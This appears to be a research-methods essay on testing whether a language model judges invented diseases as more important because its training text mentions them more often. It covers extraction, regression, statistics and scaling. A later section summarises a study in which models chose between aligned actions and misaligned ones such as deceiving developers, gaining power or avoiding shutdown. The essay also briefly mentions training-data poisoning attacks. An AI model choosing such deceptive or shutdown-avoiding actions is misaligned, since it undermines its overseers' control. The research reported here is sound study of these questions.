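
If recall and importance questions are asked in the same conversation, the importance questions must come first. Otherwise, a model that has just written that Dorvane disease kills 1,000 people can read the toll from the conversation instead of retrieving it from its weights. Stating the tolls in the importance question is a separate test.

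### Getting a clear answer from the model

The method used to extract answers from a model's replies can change the results considerably. Attia and Chudziak asked models to end each reply with a labelled line giving their verdict. When models named the party that put the most emphasis on an issue in this way, their answers agreed with their own ratings 86.2 per cent of the time. In another run without the labelled line, a program searched the text for phrases such as "the most" and took the nearest party name, and agreement fell to 58.0 per cent. In about a quarter of the replies, the program recorded the same party as giving the issue both the most and the least emphasis, so the program probably caused most of the apparent inconsistency.

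Missing answers can also bias the results. Claude Sonnet declined to place a party in 54.2 per cent of cases, while the other six models declined in 0 to 15.3 per cent. The instructions told the models to say when they were unsure. In a disease experiment, a model might decline more often when a disease has few documents, and its remaining answers about such diseases would not be typical. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two names avoids most of this problem, because it gives a preference even when the model would decline to answer. The researcher should still report how often the model declined at each mention count.

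### Popular wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for testing magnitude recall, but a model may favour some options whether or not they are correct. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, took 12,210 factual questions and varied the popularity of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 models with up to 32 billion weights. In the hardest version, all three wrong answers were more popular than the correct one. The paper's main result is that models chose popular wrong answers 66 per cent of the time.

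That figure matches one model's result on one set of questions. It is the share of answers in which the model chose one of the two most popular options, which random guessing would do half the time. For four other models on the same questions, the share ranged from 45 to 63 per cent. The table shows the percentage of answers in which models chose the correct option.

| Model | Random wrong answers | All more popular than the correct answer | All less popular than the correct answer |
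|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

If popular names drew these models away from the truth, accuracy should be lowest in the middle column, but it isn't. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers may be easier to rule out because they fit the question less well. That is possible, but it means that the wrong answers differed in plausibility as well as popularity. (The last column is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used random wrong answers whenever they could not find enough unpopular ones.)

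Two of the paper's other arguments are weaker than they look. The first is a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and choosing a popular option. The second is that when models got a question wrong that they could answer without options, they chose a more popular answer 99.8 per cent of the time. In the hardest version, every wrong answer is more popular than the correct one, so even a model that ignored popularity would produce similar results.

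There is some evidence that popular wrong answers lower accuracy. With one very popular wrong answer and two moderately popular ones, accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower than with random wrong answers in all four models in the table. Accuracy also fell in larger commercial models when all the wrong answers were popular, from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also reports that Claude chose one of the two most popular options in 50.5 per cent of these questions. Those choices were all wrong, because the correct answer was always the least popular. The 58.7 per cent correct and 50.5 per cent wrong add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one figure must be wrong.

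A disease experiment can easily avoid the problem by asking how many people Dorvane disease kills and offering the four death tolls as answers, instead of asking which of four diseases kills a million people. Each toll is correct for four diseases, one at each level of mention count, so a model's general preference for one number cannot favour frequently mentioned diseases.

Adding an option such as "both matter equally" could also make two models with the same preferences look quite different, because models seem to differ greatly in how readily they choose such an option. In the paper, when "none of the above" was correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3.2 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6 per cent.

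### Whether coverage raises importance or every rating

A model might rate a familiar disease as more important only because it rates familiar things higher whatever the question. Bouleimen and colleagues tested for this in their social media experiment by asking about truth, interest and sentiment as well as importance. The table shows how much higher the models rated statements that had appeared in all five feeds than statements they had not seen, in points on the seven-point scales.

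| Rating | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4b | GPT-5-nano | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | +1.18 | +0.61 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Truth | +1.01 | +0.98 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Interest | +0.53 | +0.08 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Sentiment (sad to cheerful) | +0.38 | +0.70 | −0.08 | −0.32 |

Qwen was the only model for which repetition raised importance ratings more than any other rating. Gemma rated repeated statements as more important, but its cheerfulness ratings rose slightly more, so it would be odd to conclude that repetition had a special effect on its judgment of importance. GPT-5-nano's differences in importance and truth ratings were not significant.

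This repetition was in the prompt, not in training. Most of the statements were trivia, such as "Spiders have exactly six legs", and rating how important a statement is differs from rating how important a problem is. The models had also acted on the repeated statement before they rated it. In the paper's example conversation, the model reshared it twice, so a higher rating could partly reflect consistency with its earlier behaviour.

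*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin and colleagues, 2023), the earlier experiment, used the same four kinds of rating on a six-point scale. The model rated statements on one quality and later on the same or a different one, in every combination. This design can distinguish a change in how true a statement seems from a general tendency to rate repeated statements higher. According to Bouleimen and colleagues' summary, repetition significantly raised only the truth ratings.

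The disease experiment should include similar comparison questions, such as how interesting each disease is to read about and how pleasant its name sounds. If increasing a disease's coverage from 100 to 10,000 documents raises its importance rating and the pleasantness rating of its name by one point each, coverage is probably raising ratings in general. Pairwise questions can include a comparable check, such as which disease has the more pleasant name.

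Bouleimen and colleagues ran every conversation three times and got nearly identical ratings, even at the higher of the two randomness settings. Their 336,000 ratings therefore contain little more information than 112,000 would have. The randomly chosen posts around a statement affected the ratings far more. A researcher with a fixed number of questions should use them to test new wordings and newly trained models rather than exact repeats.

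## Analysing the results, with a worked example

Three numbers can summarise a model's pairwise choices: its preference for the first-named disease, its weight on mention count and its weight on stated magnitude. A logistic regression estimates all three together. For a question that names disease *i* first and disease *j* second, the equation is

log-odds of choosing *i* = *p* + *b*(*m*<sub>i</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>) + *c*(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)

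- *p* is the position term, the amount that being named first adds to the log-odds.
- *m* is the base-10 logarithm of a disease's mention count, in documents.
- *s* is the base-10 logarithm of its stated magnitude, in deaths per year.
- *b* is the amount that a tenfold lead in mentions adds to the log-odds.
- *c* is the amount that a tenfold lead in deaths adds.

(The letters differ from those in the score *j* = *am* + *bs*, where *a* was the weight on mentions.) Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), so log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half.

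The exchange rate follows from the two weights. Suppose one disease has ten times the mentions of another but only 1/*F* of the deaths. Its lead in mentions adds *b* to the log-odds, and its deficit in deaths subtracts *c* × log<sub>10</sub>*F*. The two cancel when log<sub>10</sub>*F* = *b*/*c*, which gives

*F* = 10<sup>*b*/*c*</sup>.

### One pair of diseases

The weights in this worked example are all illustrative, with *b* set to 0.6 and *c* to 0.9. Dorvane disease is mentioned in 1,000 documents and kills 10,000 people a year, while Kelmire disease is mentioned in 10 documents and kills 1,000,000. Dorvane has a hundred times as many mentions, which adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing it, but a hundredth as many deaths, which subtracts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The position term cancels over the two orders, leaving −0.6, so the model chooses Dorvane 35 per cent of the time.

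If mentions had no weight, the model would choose Dorvane only 14 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at this pair might miss the effect of mentions, because the model still usually gets it right.

The exchange rate is 10<sup>0.6/0.9</sup>, or 4.6, so a tenfold lead in mentions offsets a 4.6-fold deficit in deaths. A hundredfold lead offsets a deficit of about 22-fold, which is less than Dorvane's hundredfold deficit.

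The exchange rate depends only on the ratio of the weights, so the researcher can also estimate it from the ratings and budgets. For ratings, the researcher regresses each disease's rating on *m* and *s*. For budgets, the outcome in the regression is the logarithm of the ratio between two amounts. The weights will be in different units, but *b*/*c* should be about the same if all three measures reflect one underlying preference.

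The exchange rate may well differ between question formats. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models to judge flights, apartments and hotels in dollars. The difference between a model's answers about two single offers should have matched the price change it gave as making a user indifferent between them, but the two figures persistently differed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries shifted with the deployment context. If the exchange rate is 4.6 for pairwise choices and 1.5 for ratings, the researcher should report both figures rather than average them.

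### Getting the weights right

A regression that leaves out the position term underestimates the model's sensitivity to everything else, even when the researcher asks every question in both orders. In an example from *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting order effects in AI rankings, a judge's true sensitivity to quality was 1, but a regression that ignored a position effect of 4 estimated it at 0.08. A judge with such a strong preference for one position picks it almost every time, so its answers barely change with quality.

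In the disease experiment, *b* and *c* would shrink by similar proportions, so the exchange rate would stay roughly the same, but comparisons between checkpoints would be misleading. If *p* rose from 0 to 2 during training, both weights in a regression that omitted *p* would fall by more than half for closely matched diseases, even though the model's use of mentions and deaths had not changed.

The regression in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* includes position, but its weights do not directly give an exchange rate. The researchers rescaled every predictor to have a standard deviation of 1 and added a penalty that pushes weak weights towards zero. This suited comparing predictors by drop-one accuracy. But in a disease grid running from 100 to 10,000 documents and from 1,000 to 1,000,000 deaths, the rescaling alone would turn an exchange rate of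 4.6 into 2.8, because mentions vary over a narrower range than deaths. The disease regression should use unscaled logarithms and no penalty.

The basic equation also assumes that extra mentions change the scores of mild and deadly diseases equally. If mentions only help the model learn death tolls, they should raise the scores of deadly diseases and lower those of mild ones. These effects can cancel, giving a *b* near zero even when the model's choices depend heavily on coverage. To detect this, the researcher can add the weighted product of *m* and *s*, each measured from its average, to every disease's score. If *c* is 0.9 and the weight on the product is 0.4, a tenfold lead in deaths adds 1.5 to the score among diseases with 10,000 documents but only 0.3 among those with 10, so a single exchange rate between mentions and deaths would be misleading.

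Fitting the equation also doesn't establish that each tenfold increase in mentions has the same effect. Replacing *m* with a separate term for each of the four levels would show whether most of the effect comes from one step, such as the increase from 10 to 100 documents.

Finally, the researcher should check how well mentions and deaths explain the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference scores to seven models' choices in four subject areas and correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on pairs it had held back. This shows that the choices follow a consistent ranking, but not what explains it, because a ranking based on the sound of the names could be just as consistent. A harder test is to leave out one disease entirely, estimate *b* and *c* from the other fifteen, and predict the fifteen choices that involve it.

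### Splitting the results by recall

The weights of 0.6 and 0.9 could hide large differences between diseases whose tolls the model recalls and those whose tolls it does not. Suppose the researcher runs separate regressions for the two groups and gets these results for pairs like Dorvane and Kelmire.

| Pairs | *b* | *c* | Chooses the much-mentioned, less deadly disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 0.9 | 35% |
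| Both tolls recalled | 0.2 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Neither toll recalled | 0.9 | 0.1 | 83% |

The obvious conclusion is that the model uses coverage to make up for missing figures and largely ignores it otherwise. The fall in *c* is no surprise, since a model cannot use a toll it has not learned. The argument rests on *b*, which is more than four times as large when the model recalls neither toll. (The exchange rate in the last row would be 10<sup>9</sup>. When *c* is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless and the researcher should report only the weights.)

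But mentions can affect recall, so splitting diseases by whether the model recalls their tolls partly sorts them by mention count, whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Suppose that half of the diseases at each mention count have memorable names, and that a memorable name adds 1 to a disease's log-odds of being chosen. The model recalls the toll of every disease with 1,000 documents, but recalls the toll of a disease with 10 documents only if its name is memorable. Among the diseases whose tolls the model recalls, all of those with 10 documents then have memorable names, compared with half of those with 1,000.

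If the true *b* is 0.6, a hundredfold lead in mentions adds 1.2 to a disease's judged importance. Among recalled diseases with equal tolls, the names reduce this difference by 0.5, to 0.7, so the regression gives a *b* of 0.35. Recall seems to have cut the weight by almost half, even though the model uses mentions in the same way for every disease. If memorable names instead made diseases sound trivial and subtracted 1 from their judged importance, the estimate would rise to 0.85.

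This problem is common in experiments on people. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals had controlled for, or selected on, something the treatment could have affected. They also ran an experiment in which 1,234 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a random subset, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee.

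Adding Trump's endorsement to the judge's biography lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Montgomery and colleagues then split the participants by how close they felt to the judge ideologically, which they had measured *after* the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among those who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the others. But the endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the split compared different kinds of people, since those who felt close to her after reading about the endorsement were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it.

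Finding no significant difference in recall between levels of mention count would not solve the problem, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The split also wastes data. If the model recalls nine of the sixteen tolls, it recalls both tolls in 36 of the 120 pairs, neither in 21 and only one in 63.

One remedy is to fix the number of documents that state each toll, as in the main corpus design, and to estimate *b* from all 120 pairs, whether or not the model recalls the tolls. To test whether recall matters, the researcher can then vary it by changing how many documents state each toll. If the least-mentioned diseases have 100 documents each, the toll might appear in 20 documents per disease in half of the training runs and in 100 in the other half, with the total number of documents about each disease kept the same. A difference in *b* between the two sets of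 runs would be an effect of the toll statements, because the researcher assigned them.

The other remedy is to supply the tolls in the prompt. The researcher asks about every pair with and without the tolls, so both versions cover the same diseases. If *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, supplying the tolls has removed two-thirds of the weight on mentions.

However, listing deaths in the prompt also suggests that deaths are the right criterion. Montgomery and colleagues note more generally that directly changing a suspected intermediate step is informative only if the change has no other effect on the outcome. A third version of the prompt could give the year in which doctors first described each disease. If that also lowers *b*, part of the fall seen with death tolls came from including figures at all. A fourth version could state the death tolls but tell the model to consider whatever it thinks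 relevant.

### 1,200 answers about sixteen diseases

With five wordings and two orders, the 120 pairs give 1,200 prompts. The effective sample is smaller than that because each disease appears in 150 prompts, and if one name sounds unusually grave, it shifts all 150 answers in the same direction.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual way of fitting this kind of regression assumes that all comparisons are independent. Suppose that the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, and that each disease's name and documents also shift its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5.

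| Calculation | Standard error of *b* | 95% interval for the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treats 1,200 answers as independent | 0.05 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Allows for differences between the sixteen diseases | 0.12 | 2.3 to 9.5 |

More questions would hardly help. Even with a million answers about the same sixteen diseases, the standard error would stay above 0.11.

Such errors can be just as large in ordinary tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of a model's score on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made it 3.05 times as large. Miller also gives an example, with answers marked right or wrong, in which asking each question repeatedly can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Using the model's answer probabilities removes the same two-thirds without repeated sampling.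 The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against making answers steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model that otherwise chooses Kelmire 65 per cent of the time would choose it every time, and the regression would greatly overestimate both weights.

Pairs of diseases overlap in a more complicated way than questions about a passage. The pair Dorvane and Kelmire shares a disease with 28 of the other 119 pairs, and each of those overlaps with others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, derived standard errors that allow for this kind of overlap, including in logistic regression. In their simulations these were reliable with about 50 to 100 units, so sixteen diseases are too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT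 in LLM Evals*, also found that standard formulas gave overly narrow intervals in small samples, even when the formulas allowed for grouped questions. They recommend Bayesian methods instead.

The researcher can also use a permutation test for a single run, provided that they assigned the names to cells at random. They keep the model's answers fixed, shuffle the mention counts among the four diseases with each death toll, and estimate *b* again. There are 331,776 possible arrangements. If fewer than 5 per cent give a *b* at least as far from zero as the real one, chance differences between the diseases are unlikely to explain the result. The test does not give a confidence interval for *b*.

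Using more diseases would help more than asking more questions. Using four diseases per cell, 64 in all, would halve the part of the standard error that comes from differences between diseases. But it would also quadruple the number of disease documents to 177,760, raising their share of the small-model corpus from 2 to 8 per cent.

### Combining training runs

All 1,200 answers come from one trained model. Another run on the same documents could give a different *b*, as repeats of unedited OLMo runs showed for factual questions. *PolyPythias* found that models trained with different seeds had similar overall accuracy but often answered the same question differently. Their agreement on multiple-choice answers settled at about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking of Dorvane above Kelmire may therefore hold for only one run. Conclusions should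 rest on *b* and *c*, and on how much they vary between runs.

The simplest method is to estimate *b* separately for each of the sixteen runs with rotated names, then treat the estimates as the data. If they average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√16, or about 0.04, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.52 to 0.68. The sample size is sixteen regardless of how many questions, wordings and checkpoints each run includes.

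This interval is slightly too wide because the names' own effects add to the variation between runs, even though they cancel in the average when every name has occupied every cell once. A joint regression across all runs can remove this variation by giving each name a score that stays the same in every run. This is impossible within a single run, because sixteen free scores would fit the ranking perfectly and leave nothing for mentions or deaths to explain.

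If the researcher runs one arrangement of names with several seeds, they should average those runs before combining the result with the other arrangements. Otherwise an arrangement with five seeds would count five times as much as an arrangement with one, and the effects of the names would no longer cancel out.

The number of runs determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. With a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, about 20 runs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *b* of 0.1. An experiment with only five runs could easily miss an effect of that size, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that mentions don't matter.

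### What to register in advance

An experiment with four measures, six wordings for each, and answers with and without reasoning can produce 48 estimates of the effect of mentions. If mentions had no effect at all, two or three would still be expected to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. Before training the main models, the researcher should therefore publish a plan that fixes:

- the main result, for example *b* from pairwise choices without reasoning at the final checkpoint, averaged over all wordings
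- the exact prompts, the regression equation and the rule for counting a toll as recalled
- the number of runs, the seeds and the assignment of names to cells in each run
- the smallest effect that would matter, for example an exchange rate of 1.5
- the treatment of refusals and failed runs.

Researchers can use the smallest effect of interest to interpret a negative result. If the whole interval for the exchange rate lies between 1/1.5 and 1.5, they can conclude that any effect of mentions is small. If the interval runs from 0.8 to 6, the experiment is inconclusive.

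Researchers need to set a rule for handling failed runs before they see *b*, because dropping runs afterwards would let them choose the result. In *PolyPythias*, the only two outliers in accuracy were also the runs in which prediction error spiked during training. Such a spike is a reasonable criterion for exclusion, but the report should give the results with and without the excluded runs, in case the corpus made spikes more likely.

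A pilot can still be exploratory, as long as the main analysis does not reuse its models. The table lists results that are easy to misread, with a check for each.

| Result | Tempting reading | Check |
|---|---|---|
| *b* is well above zero in one run | More mentions make a disease seem more important | Rotate the names and train again |
| *b* is large and *c* is near zero | The model cares about coverage and not about deaths | Ask for the tolls and ask which disease kills more people |
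| *b* is near zero and *c* is large | Mentions have no effect | Add the product of mentions and deaths to the regression |
| *b* is smaller where the model recalls the tolls | Knowing the tolls removes the effect of coverage | Ask about every pair with and without the tolls in the prompt |
| *b* falls when the prompt gives the tolls | Coverage was standing in for missing figures | Give an irrelevant figure instead |
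| The model picks much-mentioned diseases as mattering more | It judges them more important | Ask which disease matters less |
| *b* and *c* both shrink during training | The model is losing interest in both mentions and deaths | Include the position term and see whether it has grown |
| One model has a higher exchange rate than another | It gives more weight to mentions | Compare *b* and *c* separately, since a lower *c* has the same effect |
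| *b* is not significantly different from zero | Mentions don't matter | See whether the interval excludes the smallest effect that would matter |

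## Judging whether a result carries over to frontier models

Suppose that sixteen small models give an average *b* of 0.6 and an average *c* of 0.9, both with narrow intervals. Each model has a few hundred million parameters (weights) and trained on a few billion tokens. When people ask about the world's problems, they mostly use frontier models, the most capable systems that companies offer. Frontier models are far larger, train on much more text, go through extensive post-training and often write out their reasoning before answering. Any of these differences could change how much the number of mentions affects a model's judgment of importance.

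A researcher can vary each difference separately and re-estimate *b*. The effect shrinks if *b* moves towards zero, persists if *b* stays about the same, and reverses if *b* becomes negative. With four runs of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, a change in *b* would have to be at least about 0.26 to be significant.

Comparing *b* alone can mislead, because a more capable model may choose more consistently, which raises both *b* and *c*. If *b* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while *c* rises from 0.9 to 2.7, mentions have a larger effect on the log-odds, but their weight relative to deaths falls, with the exchange rate dropping from 4.6 to 2.2. A report should therefore include *b*, *c* and the exchange rate.

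### From small models to larger ones

Small training runs often predict how changing the training text will affect a larger model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten collections of text and measured how well each model predicted six sets of test material. Collections that gave a low prediction error in a 57-million-parameter model generally also gave one in the 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

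Even if a model is too small to answer questions about the sixteen diseases, the probabilities it gives to their names might therefore show which way a larger model's choices would shift. But the smallest models in the study, with 40 million parameters, predicted larger models' results poorly on two of the six test sets. Both sets contain questions with short factual answers, as a question about a death toll would have. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared entirely different collections of text, which is a much larger change than moving 10,000 documents from one disease to another, and they measured prediction error rather than a preference between two diseases.

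A small run's settings can matter as much as its size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web text, one with more of its near-duplicates removed. The version that gave better results at one learning rate did worse at a slightly higher one. When they lowered the learning rate at least thirtyfold, the small model's results on 23 training collections had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models.

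This remedy probably won't work for the disease experiment, because a model whose weights barely change is unlikely to learn a death toll from 100 documents. It is better to choose a suitable learning rate for each model size and repeat some runs at slightly higher and lower rates. If *b* changes as much between learning rates as between sizes, a trend across sizes is weak evidence that size affects *b*.

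Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. When Gu and colleagues kept the mixture of biographies and web text the same and increased model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60 per cent. Three model sizes below such a threshold would all give a *c* near zero, and extrapolating from them would wrongly suggest that no model uses death tolls. Similarly, only the two largest OLMo-2 models learned to compare countries by area. A trend across model sizes is therefore informative only if it includes models that have learned the tolls and can compare them.

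### The number of mentions or their share

A larger model usually trains on more text, so the researcher has to either keep the same number of disease documents, which makes them a smaller share of the text, or write more of them to keep their share the same.

The threshold that Gu and colleagues found is a share of the training text, and a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. If its training text is also ten times as long, a fact with the same number of mentions becomes ten times as rare, so the number of mentions needed would fall slightly, by a factor of 1.4. For a model a thousand times as large, with a thousand times as much text, it would fall to about a third. If the text were instead ten thousand times as long, the fact would need 3.5 times as many mentions. These figures extrapolate far beyond the small models in which the relationship was measured,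 so they show only that the necessary number might change surprisingly little.

Souly and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about poisoning attacks, in which someone plants documents in a language model's training text to teach it unwanted behaviour. The title of their paper says these attacks "require a near-constant number of poison samples". Teaching a model unwanted behaviour is different from making an issue seem important to it.

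*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from ordinary text. The researchers studied how models store relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers represent Miles Davis as a list of numbers. The researchers tested whether a linear calculation, the same for every musician, could turn this list into the one the model uses to produce "trumpet". They estimated the calculation from eight examples per relation. They then used it to alter one musician's numbers to try to make the model name another musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked.

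The success rate was consistently above 90 per cent once the two names in a relation appeared together often enough. The average number of joint mentions needed was about 1,000 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and GPT-J trained on a different corpus from the OLMo models.

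These thresholds are numbers of mentions, not shares of the training text. They were about the same at every stage of training that Merullo and colleagues examined, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, although 1,000 mentions make up about fifty times as large a share of the text at the first stage as at the last. The result for biographies may differ because Gu and colleagues used models that were short of capacity, so every fact competed for it with the rest of the text. The evidence from OLMo is also correlational, so relations that people write about often may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency.

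A model can probably recall a disease's death toll even if the two are mentioned together fewer than 1,000 times. With five examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. The linear calculation worked for only 44 per cent of the stars.

Three kinds of run would show whether importance judgments depend on count or share. The table uses the corpus with 100 to 10,000 documents per disease, and all the figures are illustrative.

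| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Disease documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 410 million | 10 billion | 51,000 | 0.25% |
| Large model, same count | 4.1 billion | 100 billion | 51,000 | 0.025% |
| Large model, same share | 4.1 billion | 100 billion | 510,000 | 0.25% |

A fourth run, with the small model's parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, would separate the effect of more text from the effect of more parameters. In all of these runs, the most-mentioned diseases have 100 times as many documents as the least-mentioned ones. If the model's preference for often-mentioned diseases depends on that ratio, as the experiments on verbs suggest, diluting the disease documents should leave *b*, the model's response to mentions, roughly unchanged. It could still reduce *c*, because the model would learn the death tolls less well. The exchange rate would then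 rise even though *b* had stayed the same.

The researcher should write the extra documents for the large model instead of repeating the old ones, because repetition starts to harm larger models sooner. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of different sizes repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens. A 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest prediction error after 15.3 epochs, and a 2-billion-parameter model after 3.6. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 520-million-parameter model did best with 8 repetitions of medical text and 12 of legal text. It did far worse with the numbers that had been best for an 80-million-parameter model, which were evidently 16 and 24. Repeated disease documents would do less damage when most of the text is new, but a large model might memorise them sooner than a small one.

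### An experiment on how text depicts AI

The clearest warning about post-training comes from an experiment on a different question. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave more like the AI systems described in their training text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text (midtraining), and varied only the text about AI.

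The researchers trained one model on the ordinary text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one set of these documents, AI systems facing a difficult choice did something harmful or deceptive, and in the other they behaved well. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario.

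The test had 4,174 questions that put the model in the position of an AI assistant, for instance one designing its own successor. Each question offered a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked every question in four wordings and with the two actions in both orders. They had written no documents matching 1,503 of the questions, so these tested whether an effect spread beyond the scenarios in the documents.

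Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received such documents only in midtraining or only in a final extra stage of 1 billion tokens. These versions received about 500 million tokens of the documents, roughly a tenth as many as the others. All the models then had the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

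| Text about AI | Matched questions, before post-training | Unmatched questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Extra bad behaviour, throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Extra bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 |
| Extra bad behaviour, final stage only | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Extra good behaviour, throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
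| Extra good behaviour, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Extra good behaviour, final stage only | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Before post-training, a model given extra text about badly behaved AI throughout training made misaligned choices 6 percentage points more often than a model given ordinary text. After post-training, it made them 8 points *less* often. When the extra text came only late in training, misaligned choices were still 10 or 11 points more common after post-training.

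Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. This does not explain why the model's misalignment rate had already dropped substantially early in midtraining, while the share of documents about bad behaviour stayed the same. The researchers could not account for that drop.

The reversal may also be partly chance, since each model was trained only once. The error margins of one or two points cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The ordinary model, whose pretraining came from an earlier project, also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Averaging over both orders pulls such a model's rate towards 50 per cent, so its 35 per cent is probably too high and the reversal probably looks larger than it is. The result still shows that researchers can't assume an effect measured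 before post-training will keep its sign.

The experiment trained models on documents depicting how AI systems act and then tested how the models themselves would act, so it does not show that models judge importance by mention count. Of the two models given an extra 1 per cent of text about AI, one chose misaligned actions 51 per cent of the time and the other 9 per cent. Both received the same amount of extra text, so its content mattered far more than its quantity.

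Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could still use them to study importance. A researcher could ask each model to rank the risks of AI against pandemics, climate change and other real issues. If the models with extra text of either kind ranked AI higher than the ordinary model did, and the model without such text ranked it lower, mention count would be a plausible cause. But both sets of documents describe high-stakes situations, so they also give reasons to think the issue matters.

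### What different kinds of post-training do

Post-training can add new preferences as well as change existing ones. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used questions from American opinion surveys on which majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

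Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that score better than the others. Some went through both DPO and GRPO, in either order.

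On reworded versions of the training questions, all the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training set. If a group supplied 70 per cent of the answers, the model sided with it more than 70 per cent of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so always picking the most probable answer does not fully explain it. On questions that the training sets did not cover, the models shifted in the same direction but less strongly.

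The researchers also tested whether further training could remove a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set brought every model back to neutral. With DPO, a balanced set left models close to where they had started, and neutralising a strong preference required a set in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. Some models that went through GRPO could not return to neutral with any of the eleven sets, probably because GRPO learns from differences between a model's own answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces few differences.

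These results concern opinions on survey questions, and the training sets varied the share of each answer. An experiment on issues would vary how often each issue appears, without favouring an answer. Still, the results suggest that a strong preference for much-covered diseases could survive some kinds of post-training and disappear under others. The researcher should therefore measure *b* after each post-training stage, using data that never mention the sixteen diseases. Each comparison uses the same model before and after a stage, so differences between pretraining runs largely cancel out, and the researcher needs fewer runs than for comparing model sizes.

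A control version of each stage could train the model on unrelated conversations of the same length. If *b* falls equally in both versions, further training of any kind probably weakens the effect. If *b* falls only after training on answers about priorities, the content of those answers caused the drop.

### Reasoning before the answer

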